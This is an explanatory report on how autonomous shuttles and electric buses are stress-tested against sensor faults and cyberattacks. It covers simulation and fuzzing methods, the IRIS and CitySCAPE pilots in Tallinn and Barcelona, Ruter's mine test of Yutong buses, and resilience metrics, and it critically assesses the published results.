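A delay of 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 4.6% to 20%, so Roberts's conclusion that short delays have little effect holds for the success rate but not for collisions. The true increase may be smaller, because the outcomes of the normal runs add up to only about 90%. Even if all the missing runs were collisions, the normal collision rate would be just under 15%.

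An error can also start near the wheels and travel back up the chain. Roberts and colleagues added noise to the steering-angle sensor in about 1,900 simulated runs. They combined CARLA with a mathematical model of the steering and tested driving straight ahead, overtaking and turning left at a junction. This time, the shuttle finished every normal run, with only one safety violation in the normal overtaking runs, so the noise almost certainly caused most of the failures that occurred once it was added.

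With the strongest noise, the shuttle failed to finish 33% of the overtaking runs and 25% of the junction runs. While overtaking, it drove onto the pavement in 23% of runs and collided with the other vehicle in 7%. The localisation software lost track of the shuttle's position in 28% of the overtaking runs, and the planning software chose new tracks when the estimated position jumped. When driving straight ahead, the shuttle strayed up to 8.3 metres from its path, compared with 0.1 metres in normal runs.

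The controller that turns the wheels can tolerate some noise, but it can't detect an implausible reading. A backup controller that reads the same sensor might repeat the error. Roberts therefore recommends comparing the readings with a physical model of the sensor, which could reveal the fault before the planning system uses them.

### From a failed run to the faulty module

A programmer can't tell from a collision in a simulator what to repair. *ADAssure*, a method that Roberts and colleagues developed to help find the fault, compares logs of normal and attacked runs. A program searches both sets of logs for rules such as "if the steering angle jumps, the vehicle changes track N time steps later". A rule that appears only in the attacked runs suggests abnormal behaviour. Engineers then turn the rules into *assertions*, conditions that a correctly working vehicle should never violate.

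The team wrote three assertions for its low-speed vehicle and linked each to part of the software:

- **The vehicle's heading must not change by more than 15 degrees within a second.** A violation points to the localisation module.
- **The vehicle must not come within half a metre of another while switching several tracks and steering beyond 20 degrees.** A violation points to the module that compares the tracks.
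- **The speed must not jump between consecutive readings.** A violation points to the modules that generate the tracks and choose the next manoeuvre.

The speed assertion exposed a serious design fault in the shuttle's software, which had no fallback for a crash. After some simulated collisions, the shuttle stopped and then accelerated again towards its planned speed. If it had hit a person, driving on could have made the injuries much worse.

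The team also analysed a real incident in which false satellite signals disrupted a driverless vehicle near a port. The logs showed sudden changes in altitude and in the estimated position uncertainty, but the lidar-based localisation software didn't detect the problem. Roberts suggests comparing the speed measured at the wheels with the speed calculated from satellite positions, since false signals would make the two differ.

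ADAssure seems useful for finding bugs, but the evidence that it can recognise attacks is thin. The data from the real incident contained only 16 records, and Roberts reports no false-alarm rate for normal driving. (The reported computing time of one nanosecond must be a mistake, since a processor can perform only a few operations in that time.)

### Fuzzing

In the fault-injection tests, people chose each error in advance. *Fuzzing* leaves much of that choice to a program, which generates large numbers of random or partly random inputs. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, explains that testers can look for crashes, timeouts or violations of physical limits, so they don't need a full description of correct behaviour.

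A fuzzer starts with a working example, changes it slightly and runs the test. Many fuzzers then score the result, for instance by how close the vehicle came to a collision, and use the most promising inputs as starting points for the next round. This saves a lot of time, because most random changes don't bring the vehicle any closer to failing.

Testers still need an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether a result counts as a failure. In *FuzzSense* (2025), Roberts and colleagues present a framework that lets several fuzzers share one simulator. In a first trial, it fed false lidar points to a vehicle running a newer version of Autoware. Points beside the lane had no effect, points further ahead in the vehicle's path made it plan to slow down, and points just in front of it made it stop. Roberts and colleagues treat this as evidence of a vulnerability. But a vehicle should stop for what looks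 like a wall, so stopping is a bug only if the vehicle's other information was enough to show that there was no wall.

Fuzzers can also test the instructions that a remote operator sends. Three engineers from the American robotaxi company Zoox presented such a tool at the Black Hat USA security conference in *Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands* (Hu, Gupta and de Nicola, 2025). When a Zoox vehicle is unsure how to pass roadworks, for example, an operator can suggest a path or tell it to stop. The vehicle still drives itself and should avoid obstacles even if the suggestion is bad.

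The fuzzer started with more than 300 situations, many based on complex real ones, and varied the operator's commands. It shifted the suggested path forwards or sideways, changed when the vehicle should start to reverse, or moved the place where it should stop. After each simulated run, it used the vehicle's behaviour to choose the next variant. More than 50,000 variants produced three valid collisions. One happened as the vehicle left a parking space, another as it reversed into a junction, and the third as it turned right with one vehicle ahead and another behind. The tests used software versions that were already out of date, and the engineers also showed an improved version.

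The fuzzer searched for commands that would cause failures, which is not how human operators choose them, so three collisions in 50,000 variants is not a crash rate. The number does suggest that the vehicle rejected or corrected most bad suggestions, although many variants may have been harmless. Hu, de Nicola and colleagues describe the tool in *Scenario Fuzzer* as a test against malicious commands, but it is just as relevant to honest mistakes, because an operator in Stavanger watching outdated video could send the same command as an attacker.

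### Adaptive stress testing

A fuzzer may find a collision that requires five unlikely events in a row, whereas *adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely path to a failure. Researchers first developed this method for systems that prevent aircraft collisions.

The method treats the test as a Markov decision process, in which a program makes one choice after another and each choice affects what happens next. The vehicle's software stays fixed. The program that learns is an opponent, which controls the disturbances:

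- **The state, s,** is the situation in the simulator, including the positions and speeds of the vehicle and the people around it.
- **The action, a,** is the next disturbance, such as a missed detection or a pedestrian who starts to run.
- **The probability, p(a | s),** is how likely that disturbance would be in reality.

In each time step, the opponent receives a reward of

ln p(a | s)

This is zero for a certain event and increasingly negative for unlikely ones. If the run ends in a collision, there is no further penalty. If it ends without one, the opponent loses another

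A + B × d

where d is the shortest distance between the vehicle and the person, and A and B are constants. A is large, so any likely collision scores better than a harmless run. The distance term guides the search, because a near miss costs less than a wide one. With A = 100 and B = 10, missing the person by two metres costs 120 points and missing them by half a metre costs 105.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the collision with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. The opponent learns to find it by trial and error, usually with reinforcement learning or a tree search that explores the most promising choices first.

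In an invented example, a shuttle reaches a crossing in three time steps. A person either walks across, with a probability of 98%, and is visible in all three steps, or runs out, with a probability of 2%, and is visible only in the last. The camera misses a visible person in 10% of steps, and the shuttle can stop if it detects the person at least once. There are two paths to a collision:

Walking person, three misses: ln(0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = −6.93

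Running person, one miss: ln(0.02 × 0.1) = −6.21

The opponent would choose the running person, and engineers might respond by making the shuttle slow down near crossings. But missed detections often share a cause, such as low sun. If each miss raises the chance of another in the next step to 50%, the score for the walking person becomes

ln(0.98 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) = −3.71

The most likely failure is now a camera that misses an ordinary pedestrian three times in a row, which needs a different repair. The method is therefore only as good as the probabilities it uses, and these are hard to set for deliberate attacks because an attacker doesn't choose at random.

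The most likely path to failure is also only part of the total risk, because many less likely paths could together be more dangerous. Some failures the search finds are unavoidable, as when a person jumps in front of a shuttle that has no time to stop.

### Critical-configuration testing

*Critical-configuration testing* excludes those hopeless cases from the start. A configuration is the positions and speeds when the vehicle has to make a decision. Testers use the vehicle's braking and acceleration to calculate which configurations a safe driver could survive, then test those with the smallest margin.

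With the same delay and braking as in the earlier stopping examples, a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h needs about 11.5 metres to stop. If a person steps out 8 metres ahead, the shuttle hits them even if its software works perfectly, so testers learn nothing about the software from the collision. If the person is 40 metres ahead, even poor software would probably stop the shuttle in time. A distance of 12 metres is a much better test because a safe driver would have just enough room to stop, so a collision would point to an error in the vehicle.

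The same calculation can set a limit on how long the shuttle's data can be wrong. If the person is 15 metres ahead, the shuttle has 3.5 metres to spare, which it covers in half a second. Testers can freeze the camera for 0.4 seconds and reasonably expect the shuttle to stop. If they freeze it for a full second, only another sensor could prevent the collision.

A test should start early enough for the vehicle to choose a safe speed. A shuttle travelling at 25 km/h may be unable to avoid a person who steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres away, but a safe driver would have slowed down before reaching the van. If the test starts only when the person appears, it misses the shuttle's failure to slow down.

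The method can also make many tests unnecessary. If a shuttle stops for a person 12 metres away, testers may assume that it would also stop for one 20 metres away. This assumption works for brakes but is less reliable for software, because a person further away looks smaller to the camera. The iseAuto results are another reason to be careful with such assumptions. With a starting distance of 25 metres, the success rate rose from 16% to 72% as the other vehicle's speed increased, then fell to 12% at the highest speed.

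### Do the results apply to a real bus?

According to Roberts, about 90% of published experiments on driving software attacks took place in simulation, and attacks on object detectors have had different success rates in the real world. Lighting is particularly hard to simulate. The sign attacks that rarely worked on commercial cars are another reason for caution.

Malayjerdi and colleagues checked their simulation of the iseAuto shuttle with five drives on a private road. The shuttle had to pass a parked car, because a safety assessment had ruled out a moving one. Of the two drives without an attack, one went well and in the other the shuttle came within 42 centimetres of the car. Of the next two, with false lidar points, one was unaffected and in the other the shuttle came within 38 centimetres. The team then adjusted the attack, and in the last drive the shuttle came within 32 centimetres.

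The team concludes that the drives, like the simulation, show that the shuttle wasn't reliable enough for real service. That seems fair, but the drives are very weak evidence about the attack. A difference of 4 to 10 centimetres between single runs could easily be chance, and a parked car couldn't reproduce the typical simulated collision, in which the shuttle cut in and a moving vehicle hit it from the right.

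A better check is to run the same scenario at every level. Malayjerdi's later work on iseAuto compared test drives with low- and high-fidelity simulations. If the results differ, engineers can look for the cause in what the simpler level left out.

Some simulated failures are also more likely than others to occur on a real road. A shuttle that accelerates after a crash has a logical error that more realistic sunlight wouldn't remove. If a detector misses a cyclist in simulated fog, the result is more doubtful because the fog may be unrealistic. Trusting a simulated success is probably more dangerous, since the real sensors may face a problem that nobody put into the simulator.

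Researchers also need the real vehicle's software. Without it, Roberts warns, they can't tell whether an attack exploited a weakness or the software didn't suit the simulated vehicle. The iseAuto team had the shuttle's own software, yet that software still failed more than half of the normal overtaking runs in 2022. Attack results are hard to interpret without a baseline from normal runs.

No set of tests can be complete. The false-lidar attack had four adjustable properties with three settings each, giving 81 combinations. Testing them all, at 50 runs per combination and about 100 seconds per run, would have taken almost five days for each scenario. The team instead chose nine combinations, just enough to estimate the separate effect of each property but not to identify properties that are dangerous only together. With ten properties, a full test would take one computer more than nine years.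 Chance adds uncertainty too, because a combination with no collisions in 50 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

Finding these inputs is easier for a bus on a fixed route than for a private car, because testers can copy every junction and stop on the line and concentrate on the disturbances that are plausible there. They still can't rule out failures on inputs they never tried, so a claim such as "the bus passed 10,000 tests" means little without a description of how they chose the tests.

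Some experiments also assume a very capable attacker. An attacker would need access to the vehicle's internal network to falsify the position data in the planning tests, and with that access might find a simpler way to cause a crash. Roberts replies that a malicious software component from a supplier could provide such access, and that small position errors would be harder to detect than an obvious command. The steering tests assume that someone can place an interference device near the sensor, which seems difficult on a bus in service.

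The results are useful even if the attacker is unrealistic, because many of the same errors have ordinary causes. Tall buildings can distort satellite positioning, an overloaded computer can delay messages, and a worn steering sensor can produce noise. Real attackers may also not need much skill. Roberts describes how activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones, which required no access to the software.

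## What have city pilots tested, and what did they find?

Simulations like those of the iseAuto shuttle show how false data affects driving software, but they usually leave out the systems and people that support the vehicle, such as the city's data platform, the control room and the people who investigate attacks. Two EU projects tested attacks on this wider system in Tallinn and Barcelona between 2022 and 2024. In 2025, Oslo's transport operator took two electric buses into a mine to find out who could control them remotely.

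### IRIS, an alarm system for cities

The EU project IRIS ran from September 2021 to August 2024. It had 19 partners and a budget of about €5.7 million, according to *IRIS*, a web page by its Helsinki partner, Forum Virium. The partners built software for computer emergency response teams (CERTs), specialists who help organisations deal with cyberattacks. These teams had little experience of attacks on AI and connected street equipment, and few tools for detecting them.

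One part of the software collects data from networks and devices and checks it for signs of an attack. Another passes the findings to transport operators and to CERTs in other countries. A third, the virtual cyber range, simulates a city's systems so that staff can practise responding to one.

*Raising the roof on cybersecurity for emerging cyber threats in smart cities*, an article by the EU's research information service, CORDIS, reports that five CERTs took part as associate partners. Each pilot had two rounds within six months, so the developers could use feedback from the first round in the second.

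### A shuttle and a traffic light in Tallinn

*IRIS*, a conference presentation by Serral-Gracia and Azemar (2022), describes two scenarios for Tallinn. In the first, a driverless shuttle on a smart campus sends its location, navigation data and distance travelled to a city data platform. The threat is that this telemetry stops arriving.

The shuttle can probably keep driving without the platform, but anyone using the platform to track it no longer knows where it is. Missing data is easy to detect if the shuttle is supposed to report at a fixed interval. For example, if it reports once a second and an alarm goes off after five seconds of silence, a shuttle moving at 25 km/h will have travelled about 35 metres by then. A shorter limit would give an earlier warning but also a false alarm whenever the mobile signal dropped briefly. Finding the cause is harder, because an attack, a gap in network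 coverage and a crashed computer can all look the same from the platform.

In the second scenario, which is close to the red-light example, an attacker feeds false information to the machine-learning system that identifies traffic-light colours.

The false information could take two routes. SecureCyber Cluster's *Newsletter #1*, published by a group of EU security projects around January 2024, when the pilots were about to start, mentions manipulated data from the vehicle's own sensors and data injected directly into an API (an interface through which programs exchange data). A patterned film on the signal housing would reach the vision model through the sensors, in a normal image file. If someone instead inserted the word "green" into the model's output, the model would not have caused the error, and a check on who sent the data might stop the attack.

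IRIS was supposed to identify the threat, help the system recover by itself and share what it had learned with other operators. At a red light, the shuttle would have to recover by stopping safely or switching to another source for the signal colour. There is very little time for either. If the alarm takes three seconds to sound, a shuttle at 25 km/h covers 21 metres before it starts to brake, and it needs several more metres to stop.

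A report to a CERT would therefore almost certainly come too late to protect a person on that crossing, but it could still protect people elsewhere. For example, another city that runs the same vision model could take its shuttles out of service.

According to CORDIS, the Tallinn pilot dealt with the shuttle and its remote operation centre, and covered threat identification, self-recovery and reporting. The public summaries don't state how many false traffic-light images the shuttle received, whether it ever drove through a red light, or which shuttle it was. Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) was a partner, so the shuttle was probably its iseAuto. According to TalTech, iseAuto's software can detect traffic lights, and its safety controllers bring it to a controlled stop when there is a fault.

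### A tram crossing in Barcelona

The Barcelona pilot took place at a tram stop where passengers, cyclists and scooter riders cross each other's paths. According to Barcelona City Council, the city's IT institute built and ran the test zone. Under the 2022 plan, street cameras would monitor the intersection, and tram operators would use the data to decide whether a tram could proceed.

Serral-Gracia and Azemar describe an attacker who targets the equipment and injects fake data, either to force the tram to stop or to fake an approaching pedestrian or cyclist. Followed from start to finish, the second attack would look like this:

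1. The cameras film an empty crossing, and image-recognition software finds nobody on it.
2. The attacker inserts a false message that a cyclist is approaching.
3. A sensor on the network copies the traffic and inspects the contents of the data packets.
4. The sensor reports to a control centre running Cisco Cyber Vision, a commercial product that identifies the devices on a network and looks for unusual behaviour.
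5. The control centre forwards the alert to IRIS, which checks it for known types of attack on AI and connected devices.
6. IRIS notifies the tram operators and the CERT.

The network sensor is passive, so another component has to block the false message or a person has to intervene. Italtel, which integrated the equipment, says in its case study *Smart Security for the Cities of the Future* that IRIS can instruct Cyber Vision to act and can correct the anomaly, but it doesn't explain how the correction works. A cautious operator might disconnect the suspicious device and let trams pass at walking pace until someone had checked it.

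The project presented its pilot results on 5 and 6 March 2024. According to Barcelona City Council's *European IRIS project used successfully in Barcelona*, the attacks simulated incidents or denied service, and the trial showed that the city's connected devices could interact correctly with the IRIS platform. This finding concerns compatibility, and it may come from only the first of the two rounds, since the pilots had not started around January.

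By then, the city was describing a different service that detects collisions between pedestrians and personal mobility vehicles such as scooters. Italtel similarly describes a way to protect passengers who step off a tram into the path of a bicycle or scooter. Neither says whether the project had dropped the idea of controlling the tram.

If a false message about a cyclist makes a tram brake, standing passengers can fall, and repeated false messages can block the line. If the message only triggers a warning at the stop, a single false alarm probably does little harm, but if false alarms are frequent, people could start ignoring the warning even when a real scooter is coming.

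### Could an attacker hide a real pedestrian?

Both attacks in the 2022 plan make the tram more cautious than necessary. The opposite error, reporting that the crossing is clear when someone is on it, is more dangerous.

The designers evidently considered this, since Barcelona City Council writes that the system checks whether a third party has generated or "eliminated" an alarm. But the council reports only faked incidents and denial-of-service attacks, and none of the project's public summaries describes an attempt to hide a real person.

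Denial of service comes closest, and its effect depends on what the service does when no message arrives. Blocking messages stops a tram that needs a "clear" message to proceed, but a tram that proceeds unless it receives an alarm would keep going even with a pedestrian in its path. The 2022 plan assumes that denial of service stops the tram, which suggests the first, safer design. A warning service for scooter riders probably works the second way, since a rider who gets no warning keeps going. The change in the service may therefore have made this attack more dangerous.

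An attacker could also hide someone from the vision model without blocking anything, perhaps with a pattern on a jacket. The camera system would then send a false "clear", and the network monitor would detect nothing unusual. As with the shuttle's traffic light, only a second source, such as another sensor or an attentive tram driver, could expose the error.

The same question applies to Tallinn's test site. According to TalTech, smart crossings there send vehicles the number and speed of pedestrians crossing, so that a vehicle can adjust its speed instead of stopping. A false count of zero would be harmless if the shuttle always gave its own sensors priority over the message. Testers could check this by putting a dummy on the crossing, sending the false count and measuring whether the shuttle still brakes in time.

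### What the IRIS results are worth

According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, IRIS achieved all its objectives and used the pilots to demonstrate and evaluate its tools. The report lists 21 "key exploitable results" (22 in the other CORDIS article), including the detection software, the training exercises and the three pilots themselves. The number of results therefore doesn't show how well the detection works.

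The public summaries don't give detection rates, false-alarm rates, response times or the number of people who took part in the trials. The project also wrote longer reports. CORDIS's *artificial Intelligence threat Reporting and Incident response System* lists the project's public documents, including a definition of the pilot scenarios, a catalogue of training scenarios and a description of the cyber range.

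It also includes an "evaluation and impact assessment", which is described as assessing social acceptance, meaning whether people would welcome the technology, rather than reporting measurements. Forum Virium lists one pilot demonstration as task 7.4, but no document on the public list belongs to a task in group 7. The detailed pilot results may exist but be confidential.

The list of publications is more informative. It includes ADAssure, the debugging method that compares logs of normal and attacked runs, and a 2023 paper on attacks against planning software. The best public figures on how false data affects a shuttle's driving therefore come from simulations, even though the project also piloted a shuttle. TalTech also lists a 2025 paper on attacks against low-level sensors, so the research has continued.

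The IRIS test that best fits the term "stress test" involved electricity grids, not transport. In the third pilot, testers used the cyber range and digital twins of smart grids in Helsinki and Tallinn. They fed malformed data to the grids' public interfaces to try to confuse both the operators and the automated systems. Forum Virium reports that IRIS detected the malicious data. Tallinn also took part in the shuttle pilot, but this result applies only to the grids.

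A perfect detection record in testing would not show that the shuttle is safe from attack. If IRIS detected all 20 false traffic-light images in a test, it could still miss up to 14% of such attacks, at the 95% confidence level. It would also pass the test if every alarm came after the shuttle had crossed the stop line. Conversely, IRIS could miss a false satellite position and the shuttle could still drive safely by relying on lidar.

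Testing the vehicle's resilience would require different records: where the shuttle stopped, how hard it braked, how long it stood still and when normal service resumed. Testers would also have to count false alarms. If a city network carries a million messages a day and the tool wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff get 100 false alarms a day and might well overlook a real attack among them.

### CitySCAPE's five attacks

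Tallinn hosted a security pilot in July and August 2022 as part of CitySCAPE, a three-year project with 15 partners and about €5 million in EU funding. The project's software was meant to detect suspicious values in traffic data, estimate the technical and financial damage from an attack, and notify computer emergency response teams (CERTs), according to TalTech's *City-level Cyber-Secure Multimodal Transport Ecosystem*.

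The pilot ran a driverless shuttle on the streets of Tallinn and simulated attacks on its communications, ticketing and passenger information. *Protecting Data and Privacy in public transport sector* (Podda and Luts, 2023) describes five test cases. The effects in the third column and the judgements in the last column are inferences from how such systems usually work.

| Target | Attack | Likely effect | Does it reach machine learning? |
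|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-control link | Flood it with connection requests | Operator can't see or guide the shuttle | No |
| V2X messages | Inject, replay or invent messages | Shuttle or traffic lights react to events that aren't happening | Only if a model uses the messages |
| Ticket validator | Use a manipulated card | Free travel | No |
| Satellite positioning | Send false signals | Shuttle computes a wrong position | Indirectly |
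| Passenger app | Exploit a flaw to change transport data | People wait at the wrong time or place | No |

The flooding attack exploits the way computers open a connection. One side sends a short request, and the other reserves memory while it waits for confirmation. The attacker sends a huge number of requests and never confirms any, until no capacity is left for the real operator. Each request has a valid format, so the attack can be detected only from the number of requests. A shuttle that needs permission to overtake would have to wait, while one that drives on its own would continue without anyone able to help.

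The V2X test case covers several attacks. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and resends it later. The signature is still valid, so the receiver also has to check the message's age. In a Sybil attack, one transmitter pretends to be many road users. Twenty invented vehicles could look like a traffic jam and make adaptive traffic lights change their timing.

Podda and Luts don't name any machine-learning component as a target. GNSS spoofing probably comes closest, because a wrong position can make a shuttle follow the neighbouring lane's traffic light. A more robust vision model wouldn't help against that.

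Podda and Luts call the Tallinn pilot successful and report that the tools can detect and respond to attacks as expected, but they give no detection rates or times. A later pilot in Genoa dealt with apps, ticketing and information displays. Podda and Luts report that more than 300 people took part and 70 completed a questionnaire, but these numbers measure public interest rather than security.

The result of the GNSS test would have been particularly useful, because the AVENUE team in Geneva had no access to its shuttle's logs and so couldn't explain the outcome of its own spoofing test. The Tallinn pilot may have been better able to explain its result, since the CitySCAPE team included TalTech's vehicle researchers.

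Podda and Luts write that Tallinn learned which security terms to require from companies that want to join its transport system. This benefit doesn't depend on any detection rate. A city may get more protection from a good contract than from another monitoring tool, because it can refuse a ticketing app or a vehicle before attackers can use it.

### Two buses in a Norwegian mine

Ruter runs about half of Norway's public transport, including Oslo's buses (Fortune, 2025). In the summer of 2025, it had two electric buses driven into a mine in Sandvika, near Oslo, for a test called "Lion Cage" (Bus-News). The rock kept out radio signals, so the testers could examine the buses' communications without interference.

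Ruter tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. It wanted to know whether the buses could send camera images to outsiders and whether anyone could affect the vehicles remotely. Both buses were made for human drivers, so the test didn't involve any driving AI.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could. Yutong also had access to the bus's battery and power supply control system through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The testers also found vulnerabilities in an update platform used by Yutong and other companies, which the platform's provider has since fixed.

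Some news reports went further than this. Newsday, for example, reported that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter's published account describes access that would make this possible, but doesn't describe anyone doing it. Ruter also found no evidence that anyone had misused the access, according to Møller in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*.

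The Yutong finding shows a gap in the usual defences against false data. A command from the manufacturer would have the right format, a valid signature and a sender the bus is designed to accept commands from, so a check for impostors would let it through. The operator has to decide in advance which commands the manufacturer may send and enforce that limit with something the manufacturer doesn't control.

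Ruter was optimistic about doing so because, it said, the bus had only one outside connection for critical functions and its systems were not closely integrated, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter was also developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that staff could examine updates before they reached the bus.

A year later, two specialists, one of them from the Lion Cage project, gave a more cautious assessment in *ITS Norway mener*. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) were responding to claims that operators could solve the problem by removing the SIM card. They pointed out that the 2025 test had not demonstrated this and had only led to a suggestion that operators could disconnect the whole communication module. The project planned to test such measures in autumn 2026, but Breivik and Tjomsland already warned that it would not be so simple.

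Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals can also affect a modern vehicle, and a chip can contain a hidden electronic SIM. Breivik and Tjomsland add that manufacturers encrypt their updates and treat the contents as intellectual property, so an operator that delays an update may gain time but still be unable to see what the update does. Their assessment doesn't necessarily conflict with Ruter's, because Ruter was describing one bus model and they were discussing connected vehicles in general. Ruter's solution may not work for other models.

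Cutting the data link to keep the manufacturer out would be even harder with a driverless bus, because the remote operation centre needs that link to monitor and help the bus. The operator would have to block the manufacturer's access while keeping its own, which is much more difficult than unplugging a module. Updates would also be riskier, because a new version could change the vision model that recognises red lights. At least some of the earlier stress tests would then have to be repeated.

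Ruter expects the risk to grow as buses get more driver assistance and automation. It compares the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car and wants to introduce protection before the next generation arrives.

Denmark's largest transport agency, Movia, plans to tighten its security after the Norwegian test, according to Hemmer-Hansen's *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026). Norway's government expects that by 2033, without countermeasures, about 60% of the country's buses could come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, according to Solberg's *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser* (2026). In August the government proposed security guidance for buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security requires one, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026).

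The exemption would let authorities buy diesel buses, but Breivik and Tjomsland argue that this would not solve the problem, because modern diesel buses depend on software too. They seem right about the technical risk, but diesel might still help if it gave authorities a wider choice of manufacturers.

Ruter's test was narrower than IRIS or CitySCAPE and, like them, produced no detection rates. But its published findings are more useful to another operator because they identify the vehicles, the route into the controls and the planned countermeasures, all of which someone with the same bus could check.

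### From ordinary buses to driverless ones

Driverless buses have gained approval largely through long trials. Stavanger's bus, a Karsan e-ATAK from Turkey, drove the same route with a safety driver for just over three years before the authorities allowed it to run without one, Tu.no reports. The bus in the Gothenburg collision was similar, according to *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss* (Staunstrup, 2026).

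A record like Stavanger's may not include any deliberate attacks, and a safety driver can correct a problem before it leads to a recorded accident.

An operator could close part of this gap by taking a driverless bus into a mine like the one in Sandvika. Testers there could send the bus false satellite signals, jam its reception, freeze its cameras and interrupt its link to the control room, then check whether it stops in time for a dummy. Outdoors, the false signals could mislead nearby vehicles and phones, and the jamming could cut off people who need the network. The testers would also have to supply artificial satellite and mobile signals for the normal runs, because the bus might not drive without them.

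## How is the resilience of the whole service judged?

To judge the resilience of the whole service, testers have to measure it from the moment a disruption starts until the timetable is back to normal. A safety test can show that a driverless bus still stops for a dummy when it receives false satellite signals in a mine, but not how long passengers would wait for the next bus or what would happen if every bus on the line stopped at once.

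### The functionality curve

Two EU projects, SmartResilience and InfraStress, developed a method for this. They designed it for infrastructure in general, such as hospitals, ports and chemical plants, but it also suits a bus line. Jovanovic, Chakravarty and Jelic, in *Resilience and Situational Awareness in Critical Infrastructure Protection*, plot the functionality level (FL) over time and mark six points:

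- **t0:** the situation before the event
- **t1:** the event occurs
- **t2:** functionality reaches its lowest level
- **t3:** recovery starts
- **t4:** functionality is back at its old level, or settles at a new one
- **t5:** the operator has improved the service by learning from the event, or the scenario ends

In an invented example, a software fault hits a shuttle line. Service falls evenly from 100% to 20% in 10 minutes, stays there for 30 minutes and recovers evenly over the next 60.

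| Measure | Formula | Shuttle line |
|---|---|---|
| Residual functionality | FL(t2) / FL(t0) × 100% | 20% |
| Absorption time | t2 − t1 | 10 minutes |
| Downtime | t3 − t2 | 30 minutes |
| Recovery time | t4 − t3 | 60 minutes |
| Disruption time | t4 − t1 | 100 minutes |
| Recovery rate | (FL(t4) − FL(t3)) / (t4 − t3) | 1.3 percentage points a minute |
| Cumulative loss | ∫ [FL(t1) − FL(t)] dt, from t1 to t4 | 52 minutes of full service |

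The integral is the area between the normal level and the curve. During the fall, the line loses an average of 40% of its service for 10 minutes, which equals 4 minutes of full service. It then loses 80% for 30 minutes (24 minutes of full service) and an average of 40% for 60 minutes (another 24).

Passengers therefore lose as much service during the slow recovery as during the half-hour when service is at its lowest. Halving the recovery time would save 12 minutes of service, the same as cutting the time at the lowest level from 30 minutes to 15.

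A single number can't replace the curve. A line that shuts down completely for 52 minutes has the same cumulative loss as one that runs at 48% of normal service for 100 minutes, but passengers are stranded in the first case and wait about twice as long as usual in the second.

Deciding what counts as functionality is harder. Jovanovic and colleagues give the example of an airport, where passenger numbers matter but a breach of safety rules is also a loss of functionality. If a shuttle operator counted only punctual departures, a shuttle that misread red lights as green and drove through them would still score 100% as long as it departed on time.

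### Limits set in advance

Testers turn the curve into a stress test by comparing it with limits on the lowest service level, the recovery time or the cumulative loss. For example, the city and the operator might agree beforehand that service must never fall below 30%, 90% of service must be restored within 90 minutes, and the cumulative loss must not exceed 60 minutes.

The shuttle line meets the limit on cumulative loss but fails the limit on the lowest level. It also narrowly fails the time limit, taking 92.5 minutes to get back to 90%.

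The two failures need different repairs. Starting the recovery five minutes earlier would meet the time limit but leave the lowest level at 20%. The operator might keep a bus with a human driver on standby to raise that level.

The method doesn't set the limits. The same limits shouldn't apply everywhere, because a 90-minute gap is much worse on the last connection at night than on a street with a tram every five minutes.

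DIN, the German standards body, published a specification for stress tests in 2021, *Stress-testing resilience of critical infrastructures exposed to cyber-physical threats* (DIN SPEC 91461). The 35-page document went through DIN's PAS procedure, which is quicker than the process for a full standard and doesn't require broad consensus.

### What an average hides

Functionality usually has several parts, so the method scores each indicator from 0 to 5 and combines the scores. A shuttle might score 5 for punctuality, 4 for ride comfort, 4 for battery range, 5 for passenger information and 0 for pedestrian detection, for a total of 18 out of 25, or 72%. If the pass mark were 70%, the shuttle would pass even though it can't detect pedestrians.

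Giving pedestrian detection double weight lowers the result to 60%, which is a fail. But double weighting stops working as the list of indicators gets longer. Jovanovic and colleagues put the usual maximum at 120 to 150. If 119 indicators score 4 and one scores 0, the average is 79.3%, compared with 80% if all 120 score 4. Giving the indicator that scored 0 double weight would make almost no difference to that average.

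The proposed remedy is a *knock-out indicator*, a measure whose low score overrides the average. A simple version would fail a shuttle if pedestrian detection scored below 3, whatever its other scores were.

An average inside the knock-out indicator can cause the same problem. One detector in the earlier comparison missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the detector misses 7.3% of pedestrians overall, which might still score well. Children, wheelchair users and people at night should probably each have their own knock-out indicator.

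Using too many pass criteria risks failing a good service by mistake. If measurement error gives the service a 2% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, and the errors are independent, it would fail at least one of ten criteria 18% of the time.

### Errors in a published comparison

Jovanovic and colleagues illustrate the method with two SmartResilience case studies, code-named ECHO and CHARLIE. Some of the results can't be right.

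| Measure | ECHO | CHARLIE |
|---|---|---|
| Residual functionality | 42% | 20% |
| Absorption time | 1 hour | 284 hours |
| Downtime | 2 hours | −192 hours |
| Recovery time | 279 hours | 192 hours |
| Disruption time | 0 hours | 284 hours |
| Recovery rate | 17% | −26% |
| Loss of functionality | 58% in 282 hours | 80% in 284 hours |

ECHO's disruption time should be 1 + 2 + 279 = 282 hours. The row for lost functionality uses this number, so the zero listed for disruption time is almost certainly an error.

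CHARLIE's disruption time equals the sum of its phases only because the negative downtime cancels out the recovery time. Taken literally, these figures mean that recovery began 192 hours before the lowest point and ended at the lowest point. The negative recovery rate also means that the service got worse during its supposed recovery. The most likely explanation is that CHARLIE hadn't recovered when the scenario ended, and that the software or its user assigned the recovery points anyway.

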